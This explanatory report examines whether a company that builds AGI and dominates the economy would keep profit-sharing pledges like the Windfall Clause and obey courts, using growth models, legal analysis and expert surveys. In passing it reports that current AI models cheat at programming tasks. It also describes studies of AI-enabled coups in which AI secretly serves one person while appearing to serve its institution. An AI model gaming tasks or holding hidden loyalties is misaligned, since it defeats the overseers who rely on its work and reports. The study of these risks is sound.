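# Would a company that builds AGI keep its agreements and obey the law once it dominates the economy?

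## The question and the two main arguments

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Suppose one of them succeeds. Years earlier, when it was losing money and wanted the public's goodwill, it signed a contract promising to give away a large part of its profits if they ever passed a very high threshold. Its AGI designs products, runs factories and manages the company's money, and the company comes to produce most of what the world consumes. Its profits pass the threshold, and the payment falls due. Would the company pay, and if it didn't want to, could anyone force it to?

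*The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes such a contract, which AI firms would commit to before any of them has a serious prospect of profits on that scale. The question also applies to taxes, safety laws, court orders and a board's right to dismiss its chief executive. If AI outcompetes people at every kind of work, as *Give AIs a stake in the future* argues it will, humanity's stake in the future will depend entirely on laws, contracts and property rights surviving, because people who can no longer earn a wage will have to live on shares, state benefits and other people's promises.

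Definitions of AGI vary somewhat. Salib and Goldstein (2026, *Virginia Law Review*) use the one in OpenAI's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable" tasks. They add that such systems can pursue high-level goals through long and complex plans, and that the definition does not require consciousness. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything.

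In this report, a dominant firm is a company that controls AGI and, through it, most of the economy's output. Competition lawyers use "dominant" for a firm that leads a single market, which is a far lower bar. Building AGI would not make a company dominant if rivals built it too a few months later. No company today is close to dominating the economy. None earns as much as 1% of world GDP, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile by Rose Hadshar for the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

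### What makes companies keep their word today

A company that doesn't pay its debts can expect to be sued. If it loses and still doesn't pay, court officers can seize the money in its bank accounts and sell its buildings, with police help if anyone resists. Few disputes get that far, because both sides know how they would end. Legal enforcement also protects shareholders. *Keeping Capital is the Challenge* points out that investors have legal recourse if someone steals their shares or denies them the votes that go with those shares.

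AGI could weaken the state's ability to enforce the law at several points. In court, a dominant firm might have more and better legal talent than all its opponents combined. Seizing assets works only if the state can take and use them, and a data centre whose systems obey only the firm would be of little use, particularly if the country's supplies depend on it. The police could come to rely on the firm's AI in their work, and 80,000 Hours also considers AI-enabled coups.

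Regulators can fine a company or withdraw its licence, but they need to understand what the company is doing and have a government willing to back them. Understanding the company gets harder as its systems advance faster than the regulators' staff can keep up. 80,000 Hours describes how governments' willingness might fade. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who work and pay taxes, but they would lose that reason if AI companies supplied most of the revenue. A research map on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, compares governments funded this way to those of oil states, whose political record is mostly poor.

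Lenders attach conditions to their loans, and after a default they charge more or refuse. A firm that pays for everything out of its own profits doesn't need to worry about getting another loan. Customers can take their business elsewhere only while a rival sells something comparable.

Staff are an easily overlooked check on what a company does. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Whoever runs an organization that size has to persuade many people that the work is at least acceptable, because those who disagree can refuse, leak information or leave. If AI did the work, a firm would need far fewer people and could more easily act without the consent of those who remained.

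That leaves the owners' own norms, such as the feeling that they should pay what they owe or the wish not to be remembered as cheats. AGI does not remove these norms in any obvious way. But compliance would depend on them much more, since every other check requires someone besides the owners to be able to impose consequences on them.

### The argument from lost enforcement

Put as premises, the worry runs:

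1. A promise or a law binds a company only if someone can compel the company to keep it.
2. Nobody can compel a dominant firm.
3. So a dominant firm keeps only the promises, and obeys only the laws, that it chooses to.

The first premise uses "binds" to mean that someone can force the firm to comply. A contract that the firm can safely ignore is still valid, and ignoring it may still be wrong. The premise claims only that a contract's validity does not ensure payment. *On Owning Galaxies*, a sceptical essay about AI investors' hopes of cosmic wealth, makes the same point about property. It argues that property rights are entries in government databases that always rest on somebody's power, and that the Aztecs' gold did little to protect them from better-armed Spaniards. *Dos Capital* similarly asks why anyone would respect private property on the scale of galaxies when its long-term security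 is doubtful even on Earth.

The Aztec case is good evidence that ownership can fail when a stronger party wants the goods, but not that the stronger party always wants them. The argument's conclusion doesn't require the second claim. A dominant firm that kept all its promises would be consistent with line 3, as long as it could have broken them.

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) examines how the first AGI project might become a de facto world government. It argues that a private company is the least likely kind of project to do so, because the company's own state starts with far more force and can take it over.

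Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, raised a different doubt in reply to *On Owning Galaxies*. AI companies train their models to follow a written specification, and he expects these documents to keep including instructions like not breaking national law. Anyone who wanted to remove those instructions would have to get past the company's safety researchers, its shareholders and the government, perhaps in the very short time between AI that resembles a good remote worker and superintelligence. Law and money might therefore survive the arrival of superintelligence. If he is right, the company would still be under some compulsion to obey the law, because its own AI workers would refuse to help it commit crimes. Others in the discussion were unconvinced, because today's models cheat at programming tasks despite their training and companies have been known to lie about what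 they do. Alexander defends his account as only one of many possible scenarios.

### The argument from satiation

The reply to the worry starts from motive:

1. People break promises in order to get something they want.
2. The owner of a dominant firm already has everything it wants.
3. So the owner has little to gain by breaking promises, and little reason to hoard.

Alexander supports this argument with an estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* of what share of wealth would have to be redistributed for people without savings to stay as well off as they are today. He puts it at 1% after growth on an industrial scale and 0.0001% after growth on the scale of the solar system. For comparison, Americans now redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. 80,000 Hours add a political version of the argument: autocrats repress people partly to protect their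 own position, so a ruler whose position was perfectly safe would have less reason to. They do not find this very compelling, because autocrats can also repress people out of spite or fanaticism, without a strategic reason.

How much it costs the owner to keep a promise depends a good deal on what the owner promised. A fixed sum becomes a negligible share of a growing fortune. A promise of half of all profits still takes half however rich the firm becomes, so the argument then holds only if the owner cares little about the second half of a fortune. That is plausible if the owner wants houses and good food, but much less so if the owner wants to settle other star systems or outrank a rival.

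The argument from satiation looks considerably stronger for promises to pay than for promises to submit to others. Suppose the owner has agreed to obey a regulator, or to step down if the board votes for it. An owner with every material comfort could lose all of it by keeping that promise, because control keeps it secure. The argument's first premise also overlooks some motives. People sometimes break their word out of pride, or because a promise obstructs a project they believe in, and neither motive obviously fades with wealth.

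### Could it, would it, and who would decide?

The lost enforcement and satiation arguments are compatible, because an owner may have no wish to break the firm's agreements even if nobody can enforce them. Similarly, an adult could take a toddler's biscuit but seldom does, having no use for it. If both arguments hold in the opening scenario, the firm pays the money, but voluntarily, and nobody can make it pay again next year. Further payments depend on the owner's wishes staying the same, and later on the wishes of the owner's successor. 80,000 Hours worry about this dependence in particular, because a secure ruler faces no penalty for backtracking once other people's interests become inconvenient.

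Whether the firm could escape its agreements and the law, whether it would want to, and who would decide are separate questions. A company has no appetites to satisfy, so the argument from satiation has to be about particular people. It fits a single controlling owner best. A board might act for thousands of shareholders, including pension funds whose members would welcome a larger pension, and its directors might think it their duty to look for a lawful way out of an expensive promise.

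Forethought expects that, by default, either the chief executive or the company's system of governance would control a privately built AGI. In the second case, the chief executive could still take control by outwitting the board and the largest shareholders, colluding with them, or ignoring them. Even if the governance system keeps control, those shareholders are probably a small fraction of society. *On Owning Galaxies* asks whether a chief executive whose AI was loyal to him personally would step down because the board had a legal right to remove him. Alexander thinks only an extraordinary megalomaniac would risk prison to attempt such a takeover when he could accept a trillionaire's fortune instead. Another participant answered that a trillion dollars is nothing next to ruling everything. They disagree about the second premise of the argument from satiation, that such a person would at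 some point have enough, and neither offers evidence beyond a judgment of character.

The AI itself could also be the one deciding. From here on, the assumption is that it does what its controllers ask, whoever they turn out to be. Otherwise, the people who signed the contract would no longer determine whether the firm performs it. Their contentment would be irrelevant, and a court order against them would target the wrong party. The answer would depend on what the AI wanted and whether it had its own reasons to respect human law, which is the subject of *Give AIs a stake in the future*. Alexander thinks that if the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend, nobody gets anything.

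### Evasion, renegotiation and defiance

A firm that does not want to keep a commitment has more than one way out of it.

Evasion means escaping the purpose of a promise or law while staying within its letter. For example, a landlord who promises not to raise the rent and then starts charging tenants to use the stairs is evading the promise. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, expected AI firms to do the same. In a critique written in 2020 and later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, he argued that a firm making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for that year alone. He compared this with the way large internet companies avoid tax. Spending that much makes sense only if the clause would otherwise cost the firm at least as much, though the firm has an incentive to evade whatever the amount. Leike's argument also assumes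 that the firm's owner still wants the money, contrary to the argument from satiation.

Renegotiation means getting the promise or law changed lawfully before it constrains the company, as when a borrower who expects trouble repaying a loan persuades the bank to accept smaller instalments. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft may already be an example involving AGI. For years it contained a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, reported that the clause appeared to end on 27 April 2026. Companies renegotiate laws by lobbying, and 80,000 Hours imagines AI systems that tailor a separate campaign to each member of Congress, including offers of help at the next election.

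Defiance is openly refusing to do what a contract, court or law requires. A tenant who loses an eviction case but changes the locks and stays is defying the court.

Only open defiance requires that no one be able to force the company to comply. Companies already evade and renegotiate their obligations under courts that work well. A company on its way to dominance would have growing means to do both in the years before any large payment fell due, so it might never have to refuse anything openly.

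### Why the evidence is indirect

No company has ever dominated the economy, so nobody has seen how one would treat its commitments. In *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing her work for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar warns that people have not thought seriously about extreme concentrations of power for long and have no agreed way of thinking about them. Even those who mainly fear a deliberate seizure of power disagree on whether to focus on company leaders or heads of state.

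Every case we can observe differs from the scenario in a way that matters to one of the arguments. Today's AI companies still need lenders, staff and customers, and their owners plainly want more than they have. The great trading companies of the past depended on sailors and soldiers who could desert. Very rich people, whether or not they give money away, live in countries where a court can still send them to prison. Forecasts, legal analysis and game theory can describe a firm free of such limits, but their conclusions are only as reliable as their assumptions about growth, force and motive.

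## Forecasts: could one firm outgrow the economy and resist the state?

### How far today's companies are from dominance

Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the AI assistants Claude and ChatGPT, have combined revenue equal to about 0.1% of world output. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion a year at that pace. That is about 0.06% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year.

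The two figures for OpenAI are less certain, and neither comes from published accounts. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that the company took in $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That makes $40 billion a year, or 0.03% of world output. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, puts its annualized revenue (recent sales extrapolated to a full year) at $50 billion, or 0.04%. OpenAI gave investors that number in September, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The same article says that Anthropic counts everything its cloud partners sell on its behalf as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, so the gap between the two companies is partly due to different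 accounting.

These percentages overstate how much the companies produce, because GDP subtracts what a firm buys from other firms. Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026), so about 59% of its revenue went to computing.

The gap is less reassuring given how fast revenue is growing. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the two companies' combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, though Anthropic's part of that total rests on press reports. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, it would reach half of today's world output in less than six years. Investors don't expect this. Anthropic's revenue target for 2028 is $190 billion to $200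 billion, according to PYMNTS, or about 0.16% of today's world output. A forecast that one firm will dominate the economy therefore needs a reason to think that the economy itself will start growing in a new way.

### Growth that speeds up

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by its researcher Tom Davidson, is mainly about countries and discusses companies in an appendix. It draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other strengths large enough to allow complete world domination. Davidson asks whether a country could gain this advantage simply by outgrowing everybody else, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He calls the essay speculative and says he holds its conclusions lightly.

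Economies in recent history have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If a large economy and a small one both grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. For example, if the US economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at 2% a year, it will still be eight times the size in a century.

Davidson thinks AGI could end this pattern by removing a bottleneck. Today a country can spend its income on more machines, but it can't manufacture more workers to operate them. With AGI and capable robots, it could. It could then spend its extra output on more labour, which would produce still more output. Davidson argues that this loop, combined with the feedback loops economies already have, would make the growth rate itself rise over time. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

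The simplest version of the idea makes an economy's growth rate proportional to its size. If Y is output and k is a constant, the growth rate is k·Y, so a doubling of the economy also doubles the percentage by which it grows each year. Starting from an output of Y0, the economy then follows the curve

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

where t is time. The bottom of the fraction shrinks as time passes, and output shoots upward as it approaches zero. A larger starting economy gets there sooner.

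Suppose the world consists of two economies that don't trade, with outputs of 60 and 40, and let k be 1/6000, with time measured in years. The larger economy starts out growing 1% a year and the smaller 0.67%.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 1% | 40 | 0.67% | 60% |
| 90 | 600 | 10% | 100 | 1.7% | 86% |
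| 99 | 6,000 | 100% | about 118 | 2% | 98% |

The leader gains ground slowly for most of a century, then makes nearly all of its gains in the last decade. The smaller economy never shrinks, and its output almost triples, but its share of the total falls from 40% to 2%. People there could be much richer than their grandparents and still have no means of resisting the leader.

The formula gives the larger economy infinite output at year 100, which is impossible, so real growth would have to fall below the curve before then. The leader's final share depends on when that happens. If shortages of energy or materials ended the acceleration in year 90, its share would stop at 86%. Davidson estimates that economies would at some stage have to double every couple of years for one country to reach the vast majority of world output. He finds this plausible because he thinks AI workers and physical infrastructure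 could double in weeks at the limits of technology.

### Trade, suppliers and copying

The two economies in the example are isolated, but real economies trade. If the economies of 60 and 40 traded so freely that they worked as one, both would grow at the pace of an economy of 100, and the larger would stay at 60% of the total. To pull ahead, it would have to limit trade or accept only deals that preserved its lead.

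Trade also lets the smaller economies combine. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so a bloc of all other countries would be three times its size and would outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson thinks a lead in AI might take the US above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would put the US at about 70%. The US and its allies together already produce more than half.

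No country makes everything it needs, though. Advanced chips depend on machines from ASML, a single Dutch company, and on specialist firms in several other countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output to a third everywhere. A leader that produced more than half of the world's output would still do so, and if its economy was doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to leave to get better terms. But he assumes that the break hurts both sides equally. A leader that lost its only source of chip-making machines might suffer far more than the country that made them.

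Davidson takes copying more seriously than any other objection. Countries behind the technological frontier can imitate what the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and later China grew much faster than the US for decades. AI seems fairly easy to imitate. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 drew on training techniques that American companies had developed. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own systems on its outputs, and those who buy a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

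The leader's own companies would also spread its technology, because they would be competing to sell it. Davidson gives the example of American AI systems teaching German workers to build advanced robots in German factories. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the US, so much of the new industry would probably grow outside the US too, with each generation of robots building the next in the same place. To prevent this, a government would have to forbid profitable sales and make its own citizens poorer in the short run. Davidson doubts that the US would do so by default. He thinks it would be more likely if a small group had seized power, or if the US and its allies extended their current limits on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries.

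Members of such a bloc would also have to trust one another. Once 51 people out of 100 have outgrown the other 49, any 26 of them can do the same to the remaining 25, and everyone can foresee this. Davidson suggests that allies might use AI to make a binding promise never to split, but he finds it more plausible that a shared ideology would hold them together, or that a single government would prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

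Even a very large lead could fade once technology reached its limits and others caught up. It would last if the leader had already taken resources that nobody else could obtain. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever captured most of the rest would have an enormous and lasting advantage. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of these resources, unless the first to arrive could keep everyone else out. Davidson leaves open whether that would be possible.

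### Could a single company do it?

Under the growth formula alone, a company is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world, because whoever starts out biggest has the advantage. Even if all of Anthropic's revenue counted as output, the rest of the world's output would be nearly 1,800 times larger. To outgrow it, Anthropic would need a k nearly 1,800 times everyone else's, meaning that each dollar of its output would have to add nearly 1,800 times as much to its growth rate. Only an extraordinary technological advantage could make up for the difference in size, and the company would have to use it before others caught up.

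Davidson's appendix describes how that might happen. A company becomes the first to automate AI research, improves its systems quickly and gains a temporary monopoly on the most advanced AI. It then protects its lead by buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable regulation, or even sabotaging its rivals. For months or years, it controls nearly all of the world's intellectual labour, adjusted for quality.

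Intellectual labour can't produce much without machines, buildings and vehicles, and the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of these. Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of equipment that can build more of itself, and then has nine months before a competitor catches up. If its stock doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion by then, more than everyone else's combined.

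He would bet against growth that fast immediately after AGI, because he estimates that physical capital would then double about once a year. At that pace, $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months and would take more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world built nothing in the meantime. It is easier to imagine a firm starting with $1 trillion in capital than doubling it repeatedly. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic already has at least $518 billion in infrastructure commitments, though data centres do not themselves build more data centres.

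Davidson thinks a company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still calls that outcome "strikingly plausible". A company can coordinate itself better than a country can, so it could more easily refuse sales that would help rivals copy it. In a later note, he says he finds the scenario more plausible than he did, because he now thinks the calculation should start after AI has rapidly improved its own software, not when AGI is first built. By then the company's systems would be far more capable and might design factories that doubled much faster.

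A company could also start with much less physical capital if it used trade to become self-sufficient. It could sell medicines, software and other products that only its AI could design, and spend the income on raw materials and human labour. It would use these to build robots and factories that supplied one another. It would keep its best AI to itself so that customers could not use it to compete. Once the robot economy needed nothing from outside, the company could stop trading, and the money it had paid to others would buy them very little of importance.

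This plan is weakest while the company still needs other people's goods. ASML could demand a large part of the profits from any machine the company's AI helped improve. If the company refused, ASML could wait six months and deal with the runner-up in AI instead. The company could try to buy ASML outright or outbid it for parts, but rebuilding such a specialized business would probably take many months, even with superhuman engineers. Suppliers' bargaining power therefore depends mostly on how long the AI monopoly lasts. If the company could stop anyone else from developing comparable AI, ASML would have no other buyer to wait for.

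Stopping them might well mean breaking the law. The methods Forethought lists include cyberattacks on rivals, heavy lobbying, court battles against antitrust cases, and making the government too reliant on the company to act against it. A company that used sabotage would be committing serious crimes while courts could still punish it. The public might then have some warning of how the company would behave later, if somebody was watching closely enough to catch the sabotage.

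### From wealth to force

Davidson deliberately leaves armies and police out of the growth argument. A company that produced 90% of the world's output but couldn't defend itself might lose its main data centres to a police raid within hours. Its wealth would free it from the state only if it could turn that wealth into force or make the state unwilling to use force against it.

Forethought's note on AGI and world government describes how this could happen without anyone planning it. By default, the governing board of the first AGI project would control its AI and any systems that AI builds. If AI then improved AI so quickly that the project reached superintelligence while everyone else was still far behind, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage unless others acted fast. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army or disarm other countries without bloodshed,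 and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence.

At that point the project would decide what happened to the world, whether or not it called itself a government. It could give power back, for example by publishing its models or handing them to elected leaders, but nobody could force it to. This extends the argument from lost enforcement from contracts to politics. The note is labeled a work in progress, and its argument depends on AI progress being fast, sustained and concentrated in one project. If improvements came slowly, or the project depended on outside suppliers at every step, governments would have time to respond.

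According to the note, a private company is the least likely project to get that far, because its government starts with more force and can take it over. The government can also monitor the company, and a threat to take control might be enough. Forethought expects that a government would intervene, but worries that the resulting government project would be organized in a hurry and without other countries' involvement.

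This seems the strongest reason to doubt that a company would escape the law, but it holds only if officials notice in time. A government takeover could be both clearly justified and still possible for only a short time, and the company would have good reason to look harmless until that time had passed. Officials would also need to agree among themselves, and a government that already relied on the company might prefer to make a deal.

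A state takeover would not guarantee payment either. In the opening example, where a company had promised others part of its profits, the state would control both the AI and the business that owed the money. People claiming their share would have to sue the government in its own courts. Forethought still prefers a government-led project to a private one, because democratic governments have experience controlling political power and corporate boards were not designed for that.

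### People who can refuse

Rulers, like companies, have always depended on people who could refuse to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and workers. Even the chartered companies that once governed territory had to hire men to hold it. Soldiers in established democracies seldom attempt coups, because they are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check. It identifies three developments that would raise the risk of a coup. Leaders of an institution could replace staff with AI loyal to them personally. AI could secretly serve one person while appearing to serve the institution that used it. A few people could have sole access to AI far better at strategy or at developing weapons than anything available to their opponents. All three require AI much more capable than today's, and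 the first two also require governments or armies to rely on it heavily.

Davidson, who co-wrote that work, discussed the risk with the podcaster Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He recalled a military government in Ghana that gave up power after opposition spread through much of society. The government could force people to obey, but it couldn't run the country without their help. He suggested that a ruler with capable enough AI could replace those who refused to cooperate. AI designed to refuse unlawful orders might partly restore this limit on a ruler's power.

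A company would already have access to its own best AI systems, which a president might not, but its position is harder in other respects. A head of state can openly demand obedience from military AI as commander-in-chief, and may be acting legally. A company would have to hide any loyalty to itself that it built into systems it sold to the state, and someone might discover it years later with better tests. Armies also use many kinds of equipment, and they check what they buy because they already worry about foreign spies. Davidson thought one company might find it very hard to gain control of such a complicated system. A second AI supplier would make it harder still, because each company's AI could inspect the other's.

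When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the US, Davidson said 10%, a number he called "very made up". He supposed that a coup would need a leader willing to do something outrageous and a plan that works, and gave each a chance of perhaps 40%, or 16% for both. He then wondered whether his estimate should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the government. He gave no deadline. The 10% covers coups by presidents as well as chief executives, but not cases in which a company ignored its contracts without trying to overthrow anyone.

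### What leverage states have now

States already govern very large companies. Apple has customers in most of the world and obeys the courts of the countries where it sells, which is good evidence that size alone does not put a company beyond the law. A defender of existing institutions can reasonably ask why AI companies should be different. One answer is that Apple and the governments it obeys still depend on human workers, so its example is much weaker evidence about a company whose machines have replaced the workers on whom the state relies.

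In 2026 the US government tested its leverage over the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the department labelled it a supply chain risk, which allows the Pentagon to keep a supplier out of its systems. The Pentagon began to remove Claude and barred its contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work.

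Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August a federal judge in California struck down a parallel designation that rested on a different law. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and found that the department could reasonably fear the company might alter the model to prevent it from performing military tasks. The judges did not question Anthropic's good intentions, but wrote that what mattered under the law was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Other federal agencies remain free to use Anthropic's products under the ruling.

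On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign suppliers into one that covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant one, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

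The dispute shows that the state can impose heavy costs on a leading AI company today. Anthropic says that the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and it has sued, which suggests that it expects courts to matter. But the Pentagon was acting mainly as a customer, and it could drop Claude because it could manage without it. That would not be true of a supplier whose AI ran most of the economy. Anthropic also withstood the loss of its country's defence department as a customer, though its revenue is less than a thousandth of world output. It held to its refusal, and its revenue still grew by 47% in the third quarter, while the blacklisting was in force.

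The judges' concern about Claude's built-in restrictions would apply much more strongly to a dominant firm. Whoever trains a model can decide what it will refuse to do, and a buyer may discover a restriction only when the model refuses an order. Anthropic's restrictions reflected its stated concern for privacy and safety, but the same control could make a dominant firm's data centres useless to a court that seized them.

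### How experts rate the danger

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks, including one called power centralization. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They rated only risks they had relevant knowledge of, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one.

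On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralization at 18.0% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) if companies and governments carried on as they were. They rated its severity 3.47 out of 5 on average, just behind three risks tied for first at 3.49. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell to 11%. Precautions appeared to help more against competition between AI developers, where the estimate fell from about 17% to 7%. Power centralization was among the three most worrying risks for 23.5% of all the experts, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

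These numbers suggest that many specialists take concentrated power seriously, but they measure a much broader risk than a company defying its state. The definition covers any concentration of power and resources through AI that leads to unfair distribution and greater inequality. The threshold for a catastrophic financial loss was $100 billion, less than the current combined annual revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Irreversible authoritarian rule also counted as catastrophic. Experts could therefore have given high numbers while thinking of outcomes as different as monopoly prices and dictatorship.

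The panel may also lean towards alarm, because its members study AI risks and some volunteered for the survey. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do, and that power centralization has no similar past cases against which to check an estimate. They describe the percentages as a summary of what the experts believe, not as measured frequencies.

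The experts assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments. Saeri and colleagues warn that these two could weaken together, because a company racing its rivals is tempted to press the government for looser rules.

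## Legal analysis: could a court hold the firm to a promise to share its profits?

### The contract and its brackets

In a Windfall Clause, the kind of contract in the opening example, the firm makes its promise to a "distributor", which would receive the money and use it to benefit humanity. *The Windfall Clause* outlines three possible distributors: a fund whose experts give grants to the most effective projects, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a group of teams applying AI to the United Nations' development goals.

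The payment depends on the firm's annual profit before tax as a share of world output, so the thresholds rise as the economy grows. A fixed dollar threshold might come to seem low if AI made the economy much larger. The rate rises by bracket, as with income tax. Under the proposed rates, which are only illustrative, the firm would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profits above 10%.

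Suppose a firm earned $11 trillion in a year when world output was $120 trillion, roughly today's level.

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Profit in the slice | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $1.08 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $9.8 trillion | 20% | $1.96 trillion |
| Above 10% | $0 | 50% | $0 |

The firm would owe about $1.97 trillion, or 18% of its profit, and keep the other $9 trillion.

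No company has come close to making profits this large. In 2018 Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output, and Saudi Aramco was the only firm that had reached even the second bracket. A dominant firm would be roughly in the top bracket. If its profits were 10% of world output and its profit margin were 20%, which is unusually high, its revenue would equal half of world output.

### Why a firm would sign

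Signing costs a firm little today, because it will probably never earn that much. *The Windfall Clause* gives the example of a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year. The calculation assumes that the payments continue forever, and takes 10% off their value for each year of waiting. That makes them worth $65 billion in 2019, so a 1% chance of owing them costs the firm $649 million, in 2010 dollars. The more usual way to discount at 10%, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives a cost of about $1.1 billion. A large technology company could afford either sum. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $414 million that year.

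The benefits of signing could start immediately. Customers might think better of the firm, researchers who care about the social effects of their work might be more willing to join it, and governments might be less inclined to tax it heavily or take it over. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a mathematical model of competition between AI developers, treats a windfall as a remote possibility, so firms that sign give up little expected revenue. The promise would affect their decisions only once they thought they could plausibly build AI powerful enough to produce a windfall.

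The firm gains goodwill when it promises to share its profits, but it pays only after the profits arrive. By the time it owes $1.97 trillion, it has already hired the researchers and won over the customers, and a firm that produces most of what the world consumes has little need to win them over again. A firm that can already foresee a windfall has much less reason to sign, which is why *The Windfall Clause* treats the project as urgent.

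### Why it might later pay

The promise would probably be legally binding. American courts are often reluctant to enforce a promise to make a gift, but they have traditionally favoured promises to charities. The distributor could strengthen its position by giving the firm something in return, such as publicity for its donations, because the promise would then be an ordinary contract.

Shareholders might sue to stop the payment, because directors have a duty to act in the company's interest. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, courts generally defer to a business decision that was reasonable when the directors made it. They should therefore consider the $649 million the promise was expected to cost, not the $488 billion a year it turned out to cost. *The Windfall Clause* compares the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the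 company was worth only $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax, but that did not make the original grant improper. Shareholders would also normally have to sue within three years of the signing.

The lower brackets are meant to get the firm used to paying. A firm that had sent the distributor small sums for several years would find it hard to argue that it never intended the contract to be binding. The total owed rises gradually, so evasion never suddenly becomes worthwhile, and the firm always keeps at least half of each extra dollar it earns.

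A firm might also pay because it feared that, if mass unemployment accompanied its profits, voters might demand that the state tax or seize its assets. The mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made huge profits in the Belgian Congo from uranium for the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government between $22 million and $109 million (in 2015 dollars) for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the company's profits. The offer is evidence that a company will share a windfall when it fears the state, but a dominant firm might not fear the state.

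### Closing the obvious loopholes

The simplest way to evade the contract would be to book the profits in a subsidiary that never signed it. The contract could prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the whole group's profits, including foreign profits. Keeping profits abroad, as multinational companies do to avoid some taxes, would then not reduce what the firm owes.

The firm might instead pay everything out to shareholders before the distributor could collect. That would usually be illegal, because a company can pay dividends only from what remains after accounting for its debts, including what it owes the distributor.

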